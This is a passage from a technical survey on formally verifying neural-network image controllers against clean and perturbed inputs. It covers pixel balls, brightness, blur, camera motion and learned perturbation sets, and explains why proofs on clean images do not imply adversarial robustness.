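The world models do better in every comparison, and on the braking task they use far fewer parameters. Their advantage is modest on the runway, where an RMSE of 0.0407 over 128 pixels corresponds to a distance of about 0.46 on the recall measure's scale, and an RMSE of 0.0320 to about 0.36.

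The comparison isn't entirely even. Akinwande and colleagues set the latent variables of each older generator to the centre of their range, whereas the recall measure searches for the latent values that fit best. The table therefore shows how good one typical picture is and understates how close the older generators' regions come to the real frames. The colour world model also received the true altitude of the sun for each frame. The training data for the braking generators is unpublished and may look different from the test frames. The small taxiing generator, however, had an advantage because its training data included the held-out frames. The large gap in SSIM on the braking task probably reflects a real improvement, because the older generators got the average brightness right but lost the structure of the scene.

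### Clean relative to a model

These constructions give "clean" an exact meaning. An image x is clean relative to a surrogate g, a set of states S and a set of latent values Z if x = g(s, z) for some s in S and some z in Z. In SEVIN, x is clean if x = D(z) for some z in the hull. Both definitions depend on a trained network and on the limits chosen for its inputs, so two teams can prove clean guarantees for the same controller that cover different images.

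A clean input region contains the normal variation that its maker chose to include and was able to model. Katz and colleagues included the changing view of the centreline dashes along one stretch of runway. They left other weather and other times of day to future work, so rain is outside their clean region even though it is normal at most airports. Researchers also differ in how they treat changes in light. Akinwande and colleagues treat every height of the sun as part of ordinary driving, so a proof for their colour model has to cover a low sun as well as a high one. Parameshwaran and Wang leave changes in brightness out of their clean images and count a picture 20 percent darker than the original as perturbed.

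## What counts as a perturbed input region

An engineer turns a clean input region into a perturbed one by choosing which disturbances to add, how large they may be (the perturbation bound), and what the controller should do under them. Researchers make these choices differently, so calling a controller "robust" means little without specifying the region.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to corruption, meaning unintended changes such as rain, blur or a transmission fault. It associates formal verification with attacks and testing with corruption. However, a proof does not depend on the cause of a disturbance, so if the input region contains a darkened image, the proof covers it whether a cloud or an attacker darkened it.

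### Independent changes to each pixel

The most common region in the literature is a pixel ball around one clean image x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = {x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i}.

With ε = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, independently of the other pixels. The set is a box, but it is called a "ball" because it contains every image within a distance ε of x₀, where distance is the largest change to any one pixel (the L∞ norm). Other distance measures give different balls. Changing all 5,120 pixels of a SEVIN image by 0.01 changes the image by 0.01 in the L∞ norm and by 0.72 in Euclidean distance. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.72 therefore also contains images in which a single pixel changes by 0.72 and the rest stay the same.

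Local robustness is a property of a network around one such image. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a classifier as locally robust at x₀ if it gives every image within ε of x₀ the same label as x₀. A classifier that gives all these images the same wrong label is therefore locally robust, and grouping SEVIN's images by the controller's own output has the same weakness. The better requirement for a controller is that F(x) lies in A for every x in B(x₀, ε).

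Pixel balls are a good model of sensor noise and of attackers who can alter any pixel. They are also convenient because they are boxes, the input format that verifiers handle most directly. But a ball has as many dimensions as the image has pixels, which is too many for splitting the input region into smaller ones.

### From one image to every clean image

Global robustness extends the requirement to a whole clean region X. The perturbed region is the union of the balls around all its images:

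X_ε = {x + r : x in X, and |rᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i}.

If a surrogate defines the clean region, the verifier can add r to the generated image before passing it to the controller. This raises the number of free inputs from 4 to 132 for the taxiing aircraft, because each of the 128 pixels gets its own disturbance, and from 8 to 5,128 for SEVIN's images. In *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Liu (2023) illustrates the gap between what verification algorithms can solve and what people need to verify by contrasting local robustness to sampled panda images with global robustness to all panda images.

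A union of balls also complicates the specification, because each clean image brings its own set of acceptable actions, A(x). The requirement becomes

F(x + r) lies in A(x), for every x in X and every allowed r.

The ε-balls around images that belong to different actions can overlap. For example, SEVIN's steering ranges include −0.4 to −0.1 and −0.1 to 0.1, and two pictures of nearly the same gentle bend can fall on opposite sides of −0.1. Any image within ε of both must then produce a steering value of exactly −0.1. No trained network will do that across the whole overlap, so the specification fails however well the controller drives. An engineer can avoid this by letting the acceptable ranges overlap too, or by leaving borderline bends out of the region.

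### Brightness, haze and blur

Many real disturbances change all the pixels together, according to a rule with only a few free numbers. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) points out that such changes are usually large when measured pixel by pixel, beyond what pixel-ball methods can verify. The alternative is to let the verifier vary the free numbers directly:

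Ω(x₀) = {T(κ, x₀) : κ in K}.

T is the perturbation rule and K is the allowed range of its parameters κ. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) sorts these rules into three kinds. In point changes, a pixel's new value depends only on its old value. In convolutions, it also depends on the neighbouring pixels. Geometric changes move the content of the picture.

Brightness and contrast changes act on each pixel separately, turning its value p into ψp + φ. SEVIN's mildest brightness range sets φ = 0 and lets ψ vary between 0.8 and 1.2. Haze mixes each pixel with the colour c of the mist, which *DeepCert* (2021) writes as (1 − ε)p + εc. If a lane marking has brightness 0.9, the asphalt 0.3 and the mist 0.8, haze with ε = 0.3 changes the marking to 0.87 and the asphalt to 0.45, so the difference in brightness between them drops from 0.6 to 0.42.

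Blur is a convolution. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a small table called a kernel holds the weights. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, control the strength of the blur with a single variable z, from 0 for the original image to 1 for the full effect. For camera shake at 45 degrees in a 3 by 3 kernel, the centre has weight 1 − 2z/3, its two neighbours on one diagonal have z/3 each, and the other six have none. A pixel of 0.9 with two such neighbours of 0.3 becomes

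(1 − 2z/3) × 0.9 + (z/3) × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.9 − 0.4z.

Every pixel of the blurred image is a linear expression of this kind, with coefficients computed from the original image. Brückner and Lomuscio put these coefficients into an extra linear layer in front of the network. The image is then part of the network's weights and z is the only input, so splitting the input region means dividing one interval. The layer represents the blurred images exactly because they form a straight segment in pixel space. The exact verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) can also handle combinations of such sets, since it accepts any union of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides.

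An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which Brückner and Lomuscio use as their baseline, lets each pixel vary independently between the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood. This covers every kernel of the given size that takes a true average, but it also covers images in which each pixel follows a different kernel, which no blur produces. The verifier could not prove any property with this method on the four benchmarks that Brückner and Lomuscio tried.

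*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) observes that proofs for camera shake at 0 and at 45 degrees leave out shake at 30 degrees. To cover every angle from 0 to 45 degrees, the paper lets eleven weights of a 5 by 5 kernel vary independently between 0 and 1/5. The resulting region is too broad, because nothing makes the weights add up to 1, which is what keeps an image's brightness constant. As printed, the definition allows sums from 0, which gives a black image, to 2.2, which overexposes it. (The paper's general definition adds the original image, which would move the range to between 1 and 3.2.) When Duong and colleagues compare methods, they count only counterexamples that a measure of visual similarity places close to the original, which should remove the most extreme cases.

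The same paper combines blur with a pixel ball, so the network receives the blurred image plus independent noise. This order matches a camera, where shake blurs the incoming light before the sensor adds noise. If the noise came first, the unknown noise would be multiplied by the unknown blur weights, and a single linear layer cannot represent that product.

Some blur functions are not linear in their parameters. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study of a wildfire detector, uses a blur function from the sensor's manufacturer with four parameters: two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target. The team trained a network to imitate this function and placed it in front of the detector. They consider the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Strictly speaking, the proof covers only the imitated blur. To extend it to the manufacturer's function,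 the proof would also have to cover a pixel ball around every generated image, with a radius at least as large as the imitation error.

### Camera movement and moving objects

Geometric changes are harder to bound because a pixel's value can rise and fall as the content moves past it. To find the new value, a program traces the pixel back to its place in the original picture and interpolates between the nearest pixels there. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive this for a moving camera. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance a from the image centre shows what used to be at distance

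f · tan(ψ + arctan(a/f)),

where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 100 and a turn of 10 degrees, the centre pixel shows what was 17.6 pixels away. In their example with a stop sign, one pixel goes from black to white to grey during such a turn.

For a flat object such as a road surface or a traffic sign, a similar formula, called a homography, covers all three rotations and all three shifts of the camera. It assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing comes between the camera and the surface. The original photograph also does not show what enters the view at its edge when the camera moves. Durand and colleagues fill that strip with black in their example and mention other kinds of padding, so the input region may contain pictures that no camera would record.

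The four-pixel camera from the previous section shows how a verifier can use such a formula. Suppose the white line in 1000 moves right by κ pixels, with κ between 0 and 1. Interpolation gives the pixel values (1 − κ, κ, 0, 0). Separate bounds on each pixel would again admit rows such as 0000. Bounds written in terms of κ keep the first two pixels linked, and here they are exact. If κ can go up to 2, the second pixel rises to 1 and then falls back to 0. The lines κ and 2 − κ bound it exactly from above, but the best linear lower bound is 0. Splitting the range at κ = 1 makes the bounds exact again.

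Estornell and colleagues obtain lines of this kind from an existing tool, DeepG, which computes for each pixel

w·κ + b ≤ pixel value ≤ w′·κ + b′, for every κ in the range.

DeepG finds the lines by sampling, then refines them in a loop until they are valid everywhere. Durand and colleagues use a related procedure, fitting a lower line to sampled angles, which may rise above the true pixel value between samples. They find the largest such excess using a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast the excess can change. Between two samples a distance d apart, the excess is at most the average of its two sampled values plus Ld/2. With L = 0.5 per degree and samples 0.1 degrees apart, the extra term is 0.025. The program keeps splitting intervals until it has computed the largest excess to within a small tolerance, then lowers the line by the excess plus the tolerance, which makes it a sound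 bound for every angle in the range.

Estornell and colleagues add a way to move several objects separately. One of their test systems, Acrobot, is a swinging arm with two links. Each link has a mask that marks its pixels. The upper link only rotates, while the lower one rotates and also travels with the end of the upper one. For a single object in front of a background, each pixel of the finished picture is

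α × (colour of the object) + (1 − α) × (colour of the background),

where α is the mask's value there. The position of the object is uncertain, so both α and the object's colour are uncertain, and CROWN bounds their product. The team uses DeepG for the movement itself because bound propagation through a rotation can need too much memory and return useless bounds. The resulting bounds on the picture then pass through the controller and a model of the system, which yields a box of possible next states. For pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the observation took between 4 and 26 seconds. The method needs a scene that divides into known objects, and a known state and model of motion, which a simulator provides and a real road does not.

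A simpler approach is to cut the range of a movement into small pieces and bound the value of each pixel within each piece. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) does this for rotations of handwritten digits by up to 40 degrees either way, using 200 pieces of 0.4 degrees. The verifier proved 82 percent of the pieces, but because the whole range is proved only if every piece is, it proved the full range for only 15 percent of the images.

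### Perturbation sets learned from examples

Nobody has a short formula for a wet road or a dirty windscreen. Wong and Kolter proposed in 2020 that a generative model could learn a perturbation set from examples of disturbed data. The model g takes a clean image x₀ and latent variables z, and the region is

{g(x₀, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

Here ε limits the latent variables, so the amount of visible change it permits depends on how the model was trained.

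For the robust setting in SEVIN, Parameshwaran and Wang train a new autoencoder for each type and level of disturbance, using both the recorded images and disturbed copies of them. This setting does not start from a particular clean image. Brightness varies by up to 20, 40 or 50 percent either way, and vertical motion blur uses kernels of 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6 pixels. The rest of the method is the same as in the clean setting.

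The stated limit of 20 percent describes the training images. A point in the hull need not decode to an image within that limit, and the hull need not cover every image within it. The new decoder also differs from the clean one, so the images it generates need not include those of the clean setting, although its training data included clean images. A robust proof in SEVIN therefore does not formally imply the corresponding clean proof. It would for a pixel ball, because the ball always contains the clean image at its centre. A proof at a higher perturbation level also does not imply one at a lower level. For blur, even the training sets are not nested, because the set with kernels of 5 and 6 pixels has no images with kernels of 3 and 4.

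### Errors in the state estimate

When a controller first estimates its state and then acts on the estimate, an engineer can leave the pixels out altogether. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the estimate as

x̂ = x + e, with e in a bounded set E,

where x is now the true state. The proof must hold for every error in E. Under the taxiing aircraft's steering rule, −0.74p − 0.44θ, errors of up to 1 metre in position and 2 degrees in heading change the steering angle by at most 0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.62 degrees.

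This region has two dimensions, while the image has 128. Lin and colleagues argue that the model loses no generality, because the bounds can always be made large enough to contain every error met in deployment, though larger bounds make the analysis more pessimistic. That is true, but nobody knows in advance how large the bounds must be. The theorem no longer covers the network that reads the image, and instead assumes that the network's error stays within the bounds. If fog puts the position estimate off by 3 metres, a theorem with a bound of 1 metre is still correct but does not apply.

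### When a disturbance changes the correct action

A robust specification usually has the form "F(T(κ, x₀)) lies in A(x₀) for every κ in K". This form determines the acceptable actions from the undisturbed image, which is right only if the disturbance leaves the correct action unchanged. Parameshwaran and Wang make this assumption explicit, stating that the augmentation applies to the image and does not affect the action. The assumption is hard to dispute for slight dimming, which does not change where the road bends.

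They say the method could also include rotations and translations, but they test only brightness and blur. A sideways translation moves the lane in the image. If the camera has slipped on its mount, the car is still in the middle of the lane and should hold its course. If the car itself has drifted, it should steer back. The two images can be identical, so no controller that receives only the current image can act correctly in both cases. A specification that requires the original action would also count a proper correction for drift as a failure. Estornell and colleagues avoid this problem because they compute both the image and the next position of the car or arm from the same state. The action may change as the object moves, and any safety requirement applies to the states that follow.

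Whether a change to the image counts as a perturbation can depend on which action the controller chooses. Haze leaves the correct steering for a bend unchanged, but a careful driver slows down in it, so a speed controller should not ignore it. Near-total darkness also leaves the correct steering unchanged, but the steering can no longer be determined from the image. It is reasonable to want the controller to steer correctly there, but no controller can meet that specification from the image alone.

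For image classifiers, Afzal and colleagues measured how often the assumption fails that every image in the region keeps its original label. A verifier may alter a handwritten 0 until it resembles a 6, then report the network's answer "6" as a counterexample, which they call a false positive. To detect these, they used an oracle that gives each altered image a set of defensible labels, and they counted a counterexample as genuine only if the network's label was outside that set. For digits, the oracle consisted of nine other networks, and a label was defensible if at least three of them chose it. For one network with ε = 0.03, the oracle rejected 48 of 695 counterexamples. The team then inspected the images by hand and overturned some verdicts in both directions, which raised the number of false positives to 79, or 11 percent. (The paper gives 12.86 percent, which does not match its own counts.)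 For one network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the same check gave 35 false positives out of 615 counterexamples, or 6 percent. Most counterexamples were therefore real errors, at least at these small values of ε.

One remedy is a looser specification that accepts any label the oracle gives to the original image. For the digit network, this raised the number of proofs from 294 to 307 out of 993. Widening A loosens a controller's specification in the same way, but the theorem also permits more bad actions along with more good ones.

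Inputs with few dimensions need more care than images, because a small change to one number can change the situation the input describes. In Liu's example, a network predicts a person's intention from the movement of their arm, and a slight change to the path can turn "reaching" into "assembling". Training that kept the old labels on such altered paths reached 58.5 percent validation accuracy, compared with 92 percent for a method that asked experts to check the labels. ACAS Xu also has inputs with few dimensions, and a small change in the angle to an intruder can move the intruder from the left side to the right, which may reverse the correct turn.

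### Clean and robust verification compared

| | Clean guarantee | Robust guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The proof covers | Every state or latent value in the stated ranges | One clean image or all of them, with every disturbance up to the bound |
| Free dimensions | 4 for the taxiing aircraft, 8 for SEVIN | 1 for blur of varying strength, up to 6 for camera movement, 8 for SEVIN, one per pixel for a pixel ball |
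| Source of the region | Camera geometry, or a generator trained on clean images | A limit on pixel changes, a formula, a generator trained on disturbed images, or a bound on estimation error |
| Required output | An action that suits the state | Usually the action that suited the undisturbed input |
| Typical method | Join the surrogate to the controller and bound the output | Put a disturbance layer or retrained decoder in front; split neurons for pixel balls |
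| Cost in SEVIN's tests | Under 1 second per property | Usually under 1 second with a decoder, 3 to 5 seconds with bounds on every pixel |
| Meaning of a counterexample | The controller errs on a generated image, which may or may not be realistic | The controller errs under the disturbance, unless the image is unrealistic or the correct action has changed |

### Proofs for different disturbances

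A proof for one kind of disturbance rarely covers another. For example, a controller might read two pixels and compute F(x) = x₁ − x₂, with acceptable outputs from −0.1 to 0.1. If both pixels are 0.5, multiplying the brightness by any factor leaves F at 0, so the property holds for every brightness. But changing each pixel independently by 0.1 can give 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which violates the property. Conversely, a proof for a pixel ball with ε = 0.1 does not cover a 20 percent dimming of an image with white pixels, because those pixels lose 0.2. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) made this general point early by defining local robustness for geometric and brightness changes and showing that the existing definitions could not express it.

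A large enough pixel ball contains the images produced by a change of brightness or a turn of the camera, but Durand and colleagues object that it also contains so many other images that the bounds become too loose to prove anything. Proving a network robust to each of two disturbances separately also does not prove it robust to both together. Duong and colleagues found many counterexamples under combined blur and noise on networks that had seemed highly robust to either one alone.

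Proofs around sampled images leave gaps between the samples. Suppose a verifier has proved the four-pixel controller safe in a ball around each of 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. When the line falls halfway between the first two pixels, the camera produces (½, ½, 0, 0), which differs by ½ from the nearest sampled image. Balls with ε below ½ exclude this image. Balls with ε = ½ include it, but the balls around 1000 and 0001 then also share a uniform grey row, for which the specification requires both a left turn and a right turn.

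## Why a proof on clean images does not imply robustness

A proof that a controller meets its specification on every image in the clean region C does not imply that it does so on perturbed images. Each perturbed image differs from some image in C by at most ε in each pixel, but it may lie outside C, where the proof does not apply and the controller may violate its specification.

There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to show that the perturbed images belong to the clean region C, so that the theorem already covers them. This fails for pixel balls whenever a generator with few inputs defines C. The other is to add a premise that limits how much the controller's output can change between neighbouring images. Only some controllers satisfy this premise, and a proof on clean images does not establish which ones.

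### No pixel ball fits inside a generated region

The taxiing surrogate is a ReLU network that turns four numbers into an image of 128 pixels. Its input box divides into finitely many pieces, and on each piece every pixel is a linear expression in the four inputs. The images from one piece therefore lie in a flat set of at most four dimensions. (*Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) shows that a narrow layer or inactive neurons can reduce this number further.) Such a set has no volume in a 128-dimensional space, just as a plane has no volume in a room, and finitely many of them together still have none. A pixel ball of radius ε is a box with 128 sides of length 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)¹²⁸, which is positive for every ε above zero. The clean region has zero volume, so it cannot contain a pixel ball of any positive radius.

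A camera can produce only finitely many digital images, but the proof still covers only a tiny fraction of those near a given image. If each of the 128 pixels may move up or down by one brightness level, the ball around an image contains 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, images. The generator's outputs lie on flat pieces of at most four dimensions, and each piece can contain at most 3⁴ = 81 of these images. Its four hidden layers of 256 neurons allow at most about 10³³ pieces, so the proof covers fewer than 10³⁵ images in the ball.

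SEVIN's decoder ends in a sigmoid, so its pieces are curved and the argument needs a more general result. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that the outputs of such a network lie in a countable union of surfaces with no more dimensions than its input, and that these surfaces have zero volume if the output space has more dimensions than the input. The result depends on how networks are built, because other continuous functions can raise the dimension. For example, a Peano curve maps a line onto a filled square.

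SEVIN decodes eight latent variables into 5,120 pixels, so for any image in its clean region, some arbitrarily small pixel changes produce images outside the region. The same is true of its augmented region, because the decoder retrained on darkened or blurred images also has eight inputs. Parameshwaran and Wang can widen the latent hull, by 0.05 in one of their examples, but it still has only eight dimensions. Their robust guarantee therefore does not cover independent pixel noise, however faint.

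The dimension argument is inconclusive for disturbances with only a few parameters, because these can stay inside a clean region. For example, a proof that includes every altitude of the sun also covers the generated low-sun images. In the taxiing system, preprocessing shifts each image to the same average brightness, so adding equal light to every pixel doesn't change the controller's input, provided no pixel saturates. An engineer has to check whether each such disturbance stays inside the region.

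### Two controllers that no clean proof can separate

A controller may still behave well on images that the proof doesn't cover. Take a camera with two pixels whose clean images show the same brightness t in both, with t anywhere from 0.25 to 0.45. The output must lie in [0.2, 0.5]. Two controllers are available:

F(x) = 50.5x₁ − 49.5x₂

G(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

On a clean image, controllers F and G both return t, so both meet the specification. When a verifier combines each controller with the generator that turns t into (t, t), it gets the same function for both. F and G therefore have the same clean properties, test scores and simulated trajectories on clean images. If the clean guarantee implied robustness, both controllers would have to be robust.

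| Image | Pixels | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20 percent darker | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Left pixel 0.01 brighter | 0.36, 0.35 | 0.855 | 0.355 |
| Left pixel 0.01 brighter, right pixel 0.01 darker | 0.36, 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.35 |

A change of 0.01 per pixel can change F's output by up to 1.0, more than three times the width of the acceptable range, but changes G's output by at most 0.01. Although both satisfy the clean guarantee, only G is robust at this ε, so the clean guarantee does not imply the robust one.

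The construction works because F equals G + 50(x₁ − x₂), and the added term is zero on every clean image. Replacing 50 with a larger number makes the controller more sensitive without changing its clean behaviour, so no value of ε is small enough to be safe for every controller with the same clean guarantee. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, similarly show that tilting a linear classifier's boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary can bring it arbitrarily close to the data without affecting accuracy. For a curved clean region, one can add a multiple of the distance from x to the nearest clean image. This term is also zero on the clean region, but it is positive everywhere else, including in part of every pixel ball.

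Trained networks can also perform well on clean inputs and still be extremely fragile. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 94.78 percent of clean test images correctly. When an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, its accuracy falls to zero.

### The missing premise

What the argument lacks is a limit on the controller's sensitivity. A Lipschitz constant L supplies one if, for any two images x and x′,

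|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ L × (the largest change to any one pixel).

Suppose every clean output lies at least m inside the acceptable range, and a disturbance of up to ε per pixel moves the output by at most Lε. The clean guarantee then extends to every ε up to m/L, because the output moves by at most m.

In the example m is 0.05, because the clean outputs run from 0.25 to 0.45 and the limits are 0.2 and 0.5. For a linear controller, L is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 100 for F and 1 for G. The guarantee holds up to ε = m/L, which is 0.0005 for F and 0.05 for G. One brightness level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so G's guarantee covers a change of up to twelve levels, while F's doesn't cover even one. Both values of ε are exact here, because at t = 0.25 a disturbance of that size can bring the output down to 0.2. For most networks m/L is only a lower bound, and the controller may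 tolerate larger disturbances.

The same condition applies to real runway photographs, which usually lie slightly outside the proved region even when unperturbed. If a photograph is a Euclidean distance of 0.4 from the nearest generated image and the steering margin is 2 degrees, the clean guarantee extends to it only if the steering angle changes by no more than 5 degrees per unit of distance.

A proof on clean images does not always provide a margin, since "F(x) lies in A" allows outputs at the limit of A. A verifier that returns the smallest and largest outputs does provide one. In SEVIN's tests the margin may be very small, because neighbouring steering ranges touch. An image whose steering value is −0.101 belongs to the group from −0.4 to −0.1, so a controller that steers it perfectly has a margin of 0.001. The cutoff Parameshwaran and Wang apply when building the hull may exclude such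 images, but they did not design it for that purpose.

Finding a useful L for a deep network is harder. The simplest method bounds how much each layer can amplify a change and multiplies the bounds together. For the small network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the first layer has a bound of 1 and the second a bound of 2, so the product is 2. The true constant is 1, because the two neurons share the same input and never move in opposite directions. If each of ten layers overestimates by a factor of 2, the bound is 1,024 times too large, which makes the permitted ε 1,024 times too small. A global constant must also hold at the steepest point anywhere in the input space, including images of static that a road camera would never produce.

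A local bound only has to hold near the clean images, where many neurons are stable. On inputs from 0.1 to 1 the small network always returns 1, so its local constant is 0. But the bound must hold throughout the perturbed region, and measuring slopes at the clean images isn't enough. A third controller for the two-pixel camera illustrates this:

H(x) = G(x) + 100 × ReLU(|x₁ − x₂| − 0.001)

H has the same output and slopes as G at every clean image, because the added term is zero there and for a short distance around. But H outputs 2.25 at (0.36, 0.34). To exclude a controller like H, a verifier must bound the network over the whole perturbed region, with a free dimension for every pixel, which is already robust verification.

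### Why training leaves sensitive directions

Training on clean images does not prevent weights like 50.5 and −49.5. Gradient descent changes a linear controller's weights by multiples of the training inputs. If every training image has two equal pixels, each step adds the same amount to both weights. Training brings their sum to 1, as in F and G, but their difference keeps its random starting value. A realistic starting difference would be far smaller than F's 100, but an image with thousands of pixels can have thousands of directions in which training never changes the weights.

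Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and data in a flat subspace. Suppose the input has d dimensions, ℓ of them at right angles to the data, and k of the m hidden neurons are active at a data point. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights, the steepest slope at right angles to the data is at least

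√(kℓ / 2md).

If the 128-pixel runway images lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace and half the neurons were active, this slope would be at least 0.49 with probability above 99.9 percent. The number of training images makes no difference. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the slope.

A large slope does not by itself prove that a small change flips the answer, so Melamed and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a single small change flips it for many inputs at once. This theorem needs a much stronger condition on ℓ, which allows only about eight hidden neurons for images with 3,072 values. Real images also don't lie in a flat subspace, although they come fairly close. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95 percent of the variance. The mechanism described by the theorems probably operates in larger networks, but they don't prove that it does.

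Experiments support the idea that attacks move images away from the data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated images of letters from 1,000 typefaces with known transformations, so they knew the exact set of clean images, which they call the data manifold. They attacked a classifier and then searched for the clean image closest to each attacked one. It was almost always the original, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They also searched for errors on the manifold by varying the transformations. These were much harder to find, and they behave like ordinary mistakes on new data. A proof on clean images that uses a generator rules out errors on the generated surface but not the errors off it, which attackers find most easily.

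Later measurements suggest that adversarial examples occupy large, continuous regions of image space, rather than the rare but densely scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed in 2013 as the first explanation. For each of 100 test images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the smallest change that altered a classifier's answer, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on through 50 directions. With a normally trained network, people would hardly notice even the fiftieth change. The decision boundary also usually stayed close to the image between these directions.

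Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* conjectured in 2019 that such training removes the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described. The flatter boundaries are consistent with that conjecture, though flatness and tilt are different properties. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected boundary distance much more than the architecture or test accuracy did, so, as with F and G, performance on clean images was a poor guide to behavior on nearby inputs.

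Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of image space a network assigns to each class. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until the network assigned the image to a chosen class, such as "cat", with at least 90 percent confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. The starting noise already varies in every dimension, which probably accounts for part of the figure, but the result still means that almost any noise image is close to one the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust.

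The geometric explanation is less complete. In a simplified model where class regions are ellipsoids, raising the dimension reduces the squared distance from a random image to the region from about 500 to about 50. The remaining distance is about 7, whereas changing every pixel by 8/255 moves an image only 1.7.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly and have many inputs. For a linear controller with 5,120 weights of average size 0.01, a change of 0.01 per pixel can move the output by 0.51, because the small effects add up. Tanay and Griffin object that the ordinary signal also adds up over more pixels, so the ratio of disturbance to signal need not change. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and found that fooling a linear classifier still took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. They also constructed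 images that a linear classifier separates without any adversarial examples. Half of each image is noise and the other half is entirely black or white, so an attacker must visibly repaint half the picture.

However, their enlarged digits contained little new detail, and deep networks on real photographs behave differently. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions. For one adversarially trained network, the typical change per pixel needed to fool it on 90 percent of the images fell from 1.6 percent of the brightness range at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.7 percent at 400 by 400. The Euclidean length of the change rose from about 1.7 to 4.6, so the network became easier to fool only in the sense that a fainter change, spread over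 more pixels, was enough. The paper leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes the trend.

Another explanation, which Salvatore and colleagues attribute to Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that networks rely on features that predict well but are fragile. Suppose left-hand bends make each of 1,000 pixels brighter by 0.01 and right-hand bends make each darker by 0.01, while random noise of about 0.05 affects every pixel. No single pixel is informative, but when all the pixels are added together, the signal is 10 and the typical noise only 1.6. A controller that uses this sum will almost never confuse the bends on clean images, but an attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.02 against the signal reverses its decision every time. This sensitive direction is useful on clean data, so training strengthens it, whereas F's sensitive direction was left over from the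 start.

### Whether high dimension makes fragility unavoidable

Some theorems appear to rule out robust classifiers altogether. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate one by Shafahi and colleagues. The images of a class are spread over the cube of all possible pixel values with a density of at most U, and the classifier assigns that class less than half of the cube. A random image of the class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

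1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For images spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the probability is at least 99.3 percent at ε = 1. A distance of 1 is short, since two random images with 3,072 values are typically about 23 apart.

Real images are far from evenly spread. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes similar results for spheres, balls and cubes that also use the uniform distribution to measure sets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption of even spread by enclosing each class of photographs in the smallest box aligned with its main directions of variation. The box's volume was about e^(−λn) for n pixel values, and for pictures of vegetable seeds λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. With n = 3,072 and λ = 0.80, U is at least e²⁴⁵⁸, and the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 28. That is more than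 the typical distance between two random images, so the theorem gives no useful bound for small changes to a photograph.

Concentration in this sense is therefore unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Pal and colleagues, whose work Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues build on, proved that a robust classifier can exist if its classes occupy small enough regions that are far enough apart. Nobody has shown that the classes of natural images are far enough apart. Controllers can also be robust in another way, as G is, because a steering value can change gradually from one image to the next, while a label has to jump, and acceptable steering ranges can overlap.

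### When a robust guarantee implies the clean one

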